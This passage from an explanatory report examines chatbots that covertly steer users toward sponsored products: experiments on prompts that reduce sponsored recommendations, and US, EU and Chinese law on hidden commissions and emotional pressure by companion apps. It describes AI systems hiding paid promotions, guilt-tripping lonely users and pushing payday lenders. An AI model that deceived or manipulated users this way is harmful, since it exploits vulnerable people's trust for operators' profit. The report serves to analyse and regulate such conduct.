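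Asking for a table cut the rate of sponsored recommendations on the open-weight models from 46.9% to 1.0%. This result is fairly solid for the situation tested, because all three AI models that graded the replies put the rate after the request below 2%, although their estimates of the starting rate ranged from 47% to 71%. Asking for an independent adviser was much less reliable. Two of the models still recommended the sponsored flight in more than 40% of trials, perhaps because they treated the request as role-play.

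The table may have helped less than the paper's title suggests. The request also told the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, and the sponsored flight always cost about twice as much, so a model that followed the request could hardly recommend it. The cheapest-flight instruction worked almost as well without a table, and Maier and colleagues did not test a table without that instruction.

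They also compared the users' requests with a change by the operator. When the system prompt told GPT-4o to act only for the customer, its rate fell from 45% to 26%. The table request reduced the rate to zero. They conclude that a user can outperform the operator, but the user's request was far more specific, and an operator could more simply delete the sentence about sponsors.

Maier and colleagues consider teaching people to ask such questions the strongest defence they measured, and much cheaper than retraining every commercial chatbot. They also expect price-comparison services to limit overcharging. Both defences suit flights, where travellers know what a good deal looks like. But both require people to suspect a problem, and most shoppers in the bookshop experiment noticed no steering. An operator could also instruct its chatbot to refuse requests for neutral tables, or to leave the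 best option out of them.

Health and romance have no clear best option like the cheapest acceptable flight. The woman with insomnia could have asked for a table of treatments, including free ones and those a doctor would offer, with the evidence for each. This might well have revealed the established treatment that the chatbot left out, but nobody seems to have tested such a request on a chatbot selling a health product. Users are even less likely to ask for a comparison of options when an AI partner is pleading for a gift.

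Maier and colleagues describe a similar limit with payday loans. The open-weight models named payday lenders in 958 of 1,000 replies to users in financial trouble, and the researchers did not test their four requests in this setting. They argue that people in distress cannot shop around, so the developer has to train the model to refuse.

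## What the law forbids and where it stops

A company probably breaks ordinary consumer law in both the US and the EU if it has its chatbot recommend a product and conceals that the seller pays for the recommendation. The newer American laws on companion chatbots mostly require operators to disclose that the user is talking to software and to respond when someone mentions suicide. Their rules on selling, where they exist, mainly protect children. Utah is an exception, because its law on mental health chatbots also restricts advertising to adults.

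The laws differ on a slightly changed version of the widower's case, in which his app promises help with low mood and loneliness. When he writes that he lies awake until four, the chatbot recommends a $30 herbal supplement without mentioning that the maker pays the operator $10 for each sale. He buys it, and it neither helps nor harms him.

### Utah's law on mental health chatbots

Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025), better known as HB 452, took effect on 7 May 2025. Counsel Stack's *Restrictions on advertising* (2026) shows no amendment to the advertising section since then. The law covers a chatbot that meets two conditions:

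1. It uses generative AI to hold conversations like the confidential ones a person would have with a licensed therapist.
2. The supplier claims, or a reasonable person would believe, that it can provide therapy or help someone manage or treat a mental health condition.

Software that only plays scripted exercises, such as guided meditations, does not count. Neither does software that only matches people with human therapists.

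The widower's app probably qualifies because it promises help with low mood. An app that offered only friendship might not, since loneliness and grief are not in themselves mental health conditions. It is also unclear whether general assistants like ChatGPT qualify. OpenAI does not sell ChatGPT as a therapist, but a reasonable person who has seen others use it as one might believe that it can help.

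When a covered chatbot advertises a specific product in a conversation, it must clearly identify the advertisement as one and disclose any sponsorship, business affiliation or agreement to promote or recommend the product. The widower's chatbot disclosed nothing, so its operator broke this rule.

Disclosure alone would not have made the recommendation legal. The supplier may not use what a Utah user types to:

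- decide whether to show an advertisement, unless it is for the chatbot itself;
- choose which product, or which kind of product, to advertise;
- adapt how an advertisement is presented.

The chatbot recommended a sleep supplement because the widower had written about his sleep, so the recommendation would have been illegal even if it had been properly labelled as an advertisement. The operator could legally show the same labelled advertisement to every user, whatever they had written.

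The law makes an exception for the chatbot itself: an operator may use signs of distress to decide when to offer a subscription, so a therapy app could still make its offer during a panic attack. But the exception appears only in the ban on deciding whether to show an advertisement. Read literally, the law still forbids the operator to adapt the offer's wording to what the user has confided, for example by suggesting that he needs someone to talk to now that his wife is gone.

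The advertising section may also leave a gap. It does not stop a chatbot from recommending a licensed professional, or even a particular one. This lets the chatbot send the widower to a therapist, which is desirable, but it also seems to let the operator collect a referral fee from that therapist without disclosing it under this section. Laws on kickbacks or deception might still apply.

The operator may not sell the widower's messages to the supplement maker or share them with it. It may give health information to a contractor that needs it to make the chatbot work, as long as both follow federal health privacy standards. It may also give such information to doctors and health insurers with the user's consent or at the user's request.

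Utah's Division of Consumer Protection, which enforces the law, would not have to prove that the supplement harmed the widower or that anyone meant to manipulate him. The conversation and the commission contract would be enough to show that the chatbot advertised without the required disclosures. The division would probably need the company's internal records to prove that the operator used the widower's messages to choose the product.

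The division can fine a supplier up to $2,500 for each violation. It can also go to court, where a judge can impose fines up to the same amount, order the supplier to stop, and make it give up the money to repay buyers. A supplier that violates such an order can be fined up to $5,000 each time. The law does not give users a right to sue.

These fines are large compared with a $10 commission. If one user in five buys the supplement, each covert recommendation earns the operator $2 on average. A full $2,500 fine for each recommendation would make the practice unprofitable if the chance of punishment exceeded 0.08% (2 ÷ 2,500). Users cannot see the payment, so the law's effect depends mostly on whether the division investigates.

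HB 452 also offers suppliers a defence, but not against these fines. It applies only to claims under Utah's rules on unlawful and unprofessional conduct in licensed occupations, such as a claim that a chatbot practised therapy without a licence. To qualify, the supplier must have written a safety policy, filed it with the division and followed it, and must keep records of the models and training data it used.

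The policy must describe how licensed therapists help develop the chatbot. It must also explain how the supplier tests that the chatbot's output is no riskier than therapy with a licensed human, and how the supplier puts users' mental health ahead of engagement and profit. Because the policy must also cover compliance with the advertising rules, an operator that concealed the supplement deal could also lose its defence against a claim of unlicensed therapy.

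In 2026 Utah's legislators considered a broader bill on companion chatbots, HB 438. The law-tracking site Ungovr reports that it passed the House 68 to 1 but did not pass the Senate before the session ended.

### US federal law on deception

In most other states, the widower's main protection is an older, more general law, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act. It bans unfair or deceptive practices in almost every kind of business, so it applies whether the operator calls its product a therapist or a friend. The FTC considers a practice deceptive if a claim or omission is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their decision, and the agency does not have to prove intent.

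A hidden commission fits this test well, because the widower would probably have trusted the recommendation less if he had known about the $10. Section 230, which defeated the FTC's claims about Match's emails, is less likely to protect this operator, because it covers what other people write and the operator's own system wrote the recommendation. But courts have not settled how far Section 230 applies to chatbots.

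Open pressure is harder for the FTC to challenge. If the chatbot discloses the payment and then tells the widower that he is letting his late wife down, it has hidden nothing, so the FTC would have to show that the practice was unfair. That requires a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. The FTC may count small losses to many people as a substantial injury, but the operator would reply that the widower could have refused.

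The FTC has also lost one of its main ways of recovering money. According to Figueroa, it used Section 13(b) of the Act to obtain refunds and similar relief in cases of deception and manipulation until the Supreme Court curtailed this power in 2021. The agency can still order companies to stop such practices. Figueroa argues that it should also use its neglected power under Section 18 to write rules on particular unfair practices. Such rules would deter companies more, because the FTC can seek civil penalties from companies that knowingly break a rule, even for a first offence.

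Congress had not passed a law specifically on chatbots by late summer 2026. *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) lists three federal bills that had advanced, including one that had passed the House.

### The companion-chatbot laws of California, New York and other states

Twelve states have passed laws on companion chatbots, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws of New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All twelve require operators to disclose that the user is talking to AI and to have a protocol for users who mention suicide or self-harm. Ten add protections for minors.

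The five laws below differ widely on selling:

| Law | Start | Rules on selling | Whom these rules protect |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, Article 47 | November 2025 | None | Nobody |
| California, SB 243 | January 2026 | None | Nobody |
| Oregon, SB 1546 | January 2027 | None directly, but limits on rewards for longer use and on guilt when users leave | Minors |
| Washington, HB 2225 | January 2027 | No requests for gifts or purchases presented as necessary to keep the relationship | Minors |
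| California, Adam's Law | July 2027 for most duties | The same ban as Washington's, plus limits on targeted and unlabelled advertising | Minors, and adults if the operator does not check ages |

SB 243 probably covers the widower's app, because California defines a companion chatbot by what it can do, including meeting social needs and sustaining a relationship over several conversations (Gluck, 2026, *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*). But the widower knows he is talking to software and has not mentioned suicide, so if the operator has the mandatory protocol, it has done nearly everything SB 243 requires for an adult user. Someone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, but the hidden commission does not violate this law.

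Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) describes New York's law as requiring referrals to crisis services and regular disclosure that the user is talking to AI. Figueroa observes that the New York and California laws do not regulate advertising in conversations.

Washington's law addresses a common sales technique in AI romance, but only for minors. The operator must take reasonable measures to stop a character from asking for gifts or purchases as if the relationship depended on them. It must also prevent characters from acting lonely or abandoned when a minor tries to leave. These rules apply if the operator knows the user is a minor or directs the chatbot at minors.

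Users can sue in Washington under the state's Consumer Protection Act, and a court may triple their damages. But Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) notes that the law sets no minimum for damages. A family that lost $30 would have little reason to sue on its own. Oregon allows damages of at least $1,000 per violation, which makes small cases more practical.

California's governor signed Adam's Law (SB 1119) on 10 September 2026. Of these five laws, it has the most detailed rules on selling (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). Suppose a lonely 15-year-old in California receives the supplement recommendation after July 2027. The operator may not use personal information about the child to target advertising in the chat, and it must label any advertisement. It may still show age-appropriate advertising based on an interest in goods that the child expressed in that session.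 Writing about being awake at four probably doesn't express such an interest, but asking about sleep gummies might.

Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. Children and their parents can also sue for actual harm, but a purely financial loss must exceed $1,000, so the 15-year-old who spent $30 would depend on a prosecutor.

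Adam's Law might protect the widower by accident. An operator must either determine every user's age or apply the children's protections to everyone (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026). If it applies them to everyone, it is also barred from using what the widower has confided to target him. But most large operators will probably check ages, because phones and app stores will supply much of the information and the children's rules limit how long people can chat.

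Some states restrict what a chatbot can claim to be. Colorado's new law, according to the General Assembly's summary, bans presenting an AI service as a licensed health care, legal, mental health or dietary professional. Once the law takes effect, the ban would cover a chatbot that posed as a dietitian to recommend the supplement, but not one that posed as a caring friend, whom the widower might trust at least as much.

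State attorneys general and private plaintiffs have also sued over chatbots without relying on these new laws. Tobey and colleagues report ongoing cases alleging emotional dependency, self-harm and violence. Figueroa expects courts to prioritize the gravest injuries, so small purchases may get little attention even when the same kind of dependence led to them.

### Article 5 of the EU's AI Act

The EU has banned some manipulative AI since February 2025. Under Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, an authority would have to establish four things about the widower's chatbot:

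1. It used subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. Their aim or effect was to distort his behaviour materially by appreciably impairing his ability to make an informed decision.
3. He made a decision that he would not otherwise have made.
4. The decision caused significant harm, or was reasonably likely to.

The hidden commission might satisfy the first three conditions, but losing €30 on a harmless supplement is probably not significant harm. The harm could be significant if the widower was taking antidepressants and the supplement contained St John's wort, a herb that can interact dangerously with them, or if he put off treatment for severe depression. The harm does not have to be physical.

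Article 5 also refers to harm to groups. An authority could argue that €30 lost by each of 100,000 people is significant in total, but it is unclear whether a court would accept this. If it did not, a company could take small sums from many people and stay below the threshold. For a large company, the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The threshold therefore has some justification, because few people would want every misleading sentence a chatbot writes to risk a fine that large.

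A related ban, in Article 5(1)(b), covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. It also requires significant harm. Loneliness is not on the list, although a lawyer might argue that the widower's isolation is a social situation. Figueroa objects that Article 5 relies on bad intent and fixed categories of vulnerability, while companion apps can create vulnerability over time. His point about vulnerability is strong, but his objection about intent is weaker because the article also covers techniques that have the effect of distorting behaviour, whatever their aim.

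Article 50 of the AI Act requires companies to tell people when they are interacting with AI. As Figueroa notes, it does not cover advertising inside the conversation.

### European consumer law and the fine on Replika

The EU's 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive fits the widower's case much better. Under Article 7, a company misleads consumers by omission if it withholds important information or hides its commercial intent in a way that is likely to lead the average consumer to a decision they would not otherwise have made. A company can violate this rule without causing significant harm or making a false statement about the product.

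Figueroa gives a very similar example, in which an AI companion responds with sympathy to a user's low self-esteem and then suggests a beauty product in the same caring tone, without any sign that the suggestion is commercial. National consumer authorities enforce the directive, and he argues that they could also set standards for the design of such chats and even outlaw advertising targeted at individuals within them.

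Disclosing the payment would resolve much of the complaint under Article 7. An authority that objected to open guilt-tripping could use the directive's separate ban on aggressive practices, which covers undue influence. It would then have to show that the pressure was likely to significantly impair the average consumer's freedom of choice, which is harder than showing that a contract was not disclosed.

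A regulator can punish a companion app without deciding whether it manipulates people. In 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the company behind Replika, €5 million over its legal basis for using personal data, its privacy information and its lack of effective age checks. The fine did not concern attempts by the app's characters to sell anything.

The same kind of law could help the widower. What he wrote about his mood may count as health data, and companies generally need explicit consent to use health data for advertising. But he might click "agree" when he installs the app, long before he knows what he will tell it. Figueroa calls Europe's reliance on data protection law a "data-protection straitjacket" that turns concerns about persuasion and dependency into questions of notice and consent.

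The European Commission intends to address dark patterns, addictive design and unfair personalisation in a Digital Fairness Act. The Act is not yet law, and the European Parliament and the member states must agree to any proposal, which usually takes years. For now, the widower has to rely on the older directive.

### China's approach to human-like AI services

China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI services in December 2025. The draft prohibited providers from using algorithmic manipulation, misleading information or "emotional traps" to induce users to make unreasonable decisions. It also required providers of emotional companionship to let users leave easily and to remind them to take a break after two hours of continuous use.

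The ban on emotional traps protected adults as well as children and did not require significant harm, so it would fit the widower's case better than Article 5 of the AI Act does. It could also cover open guilt-tripping. Its weakness is the word "unreasonable", because an official would have to judge whether it was reasonable for an adult to buy a $30 supplement or a gift for an AI girlfriend. Final rules can also differ from a draft.

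### Figueroa's case for keeping advertising out of intimate chats

Figueroa proposes a legal boundary between commercial and non-commercial conversations. He argues that people come to an AI companion for reassurance or intimacy and interpret what it says accordingly. A sympathetic tone usually indicates that the speaker is not selling something. An operator that puts a paid recommendation in that tone exploits this expectation and makes the rest of the conversation less trustworthy.

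Figueroa finds precedents in American law. The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act addresses a trick in which someone who has just bought a plane ticket sees what looks like another page of the same checkout but is an offer from a different company, which will receive the buyer's payment details. In 1997 the FTC also objected to the Joe Camel cartoon campaign because it mixed cigarette advertising with children's entertainment. In his view, the setting was part of the problem in both cases.

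The checkout page is a better comparison than Joe Camel because its buyers were adults who misunderstood whom they were dealing with. Joe Camel involved children and a deadly product, so it gives less support for restricting the sale of a legal supplement to an adult man.

Figueroa's proposal has two versions. His opening summary calls for a ban on *undisclosed* promotion in emotional exchanges, but he later suggests amending the law to keep conversational interfaces free of any advertising placed in the dialogue or attributed to the chatbot's persona. The first version would let the operator of the widower's chatbot continue the promotion after adding the word "Sponsored". The second would stop the chatbot from delivering the paid message at all, although the app could presumably show a labelled advertisement outside the conversation. The second version is more useful, because labels did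 little to change people's choices in the bookshop experiment.

Figueroa concedes that companion apps have not yet fully adopted this kind of advertising. A critic could therefore call a ban premature. He answers that business models become very hard to change once companies depend on them, and that each loss may be too small for anyone to notice even when the total is large.

In the US, a ban on undisclosed promotion would probably survive a First Amendment challenge, because the government may prohibit misleading advertising. Truthful, labelled advertising is harder to restrict. The government would need a substantial interest, and its rule would have to advance that interest directly without restricting much more speech than necessary. An operator would argue that requiring a label is enough. The government could cite evidence that it isn't, but that evidence comes from people choosing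 books with an unfamiliar chatbot and may not apply to health care or dating.

Utah's ban on targeting could face a similar challenge. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the use of doctors' prescribing records for drug marketing. Utah could answer that its law protects what patients confide in a setting that resembles therapy. The difference is real, but it might not persuade the Court.

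Gluck notes that Oregon's law may also raise First Amendment concerns, because it restricts what an AI character can express to minors, including simulated romantic interest. Figueroa's proposal is safer in this respect because a character could still be affectionate or jealous, as long as nobody paid to have it promote a product.

Legislators have had trouble defining an AI companion. IAPP's *A view from DC* warns that a company that merely wants its chatbot to build brand loyalty could easily fall under Washington's law. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* reports that the Business Council of New York State called the definition in a bill to protect minors overly broad. Oregon's narrower definition requires, among other things, that the system ask unprompted questions about emotional topics. Fewer ordinary chatbots meet this definition, but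 an operator could avoid the law by having its companion wait for the user to raise such topics.

An "intimate conversation" is even harder to define, because the subject can change with every message. Legislators could avoid the problem by banning chatbots sold for companionship or therapy from delivering paid promotion in their own voice, whatever the subject. The same rule could apply to general assistants. OpenAI already says it keeps advertising out of ChatGPT's answers, so the rule would only make that promise enforceable.

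Advertising needs a definition too, since people often want recommendations. Adam's Law limits advertising in conversation but exempts products or services that the user explicitly requests. This makes sense when someone asks which running shoes to buy. But the woman with insomnia asked only whether anything might help, and an operator could claim that she was requesting a product. A better exemption would apply only when the user asks specifically for products, and would still require the chatbot to disclose who pays.

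A ban might remove some of the advertising income that pays for free users. Suppose a companion app costs 80 cents per user per month to run. Paid recommendations in the dialogue would earn it $1, while labelled advertisements beside the chat would earn 60 cents. Under the ban, the app would have to find another 20 cents per user, start charging or close. Some lonely people could lose a service that comforts them.

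This objection is weaker if separate advertisements earn nearly as much as promotion in the dialogue, and it does not apply to companies that already charge a subscription and want commission as well. If promotion in the dialogue earns much more, the most likely reason is that people trust a friend's suggestion more than an advertisement. The ban would then cost the company the revenue that depends on users mistaking an advertisement for a friend's suggestion.
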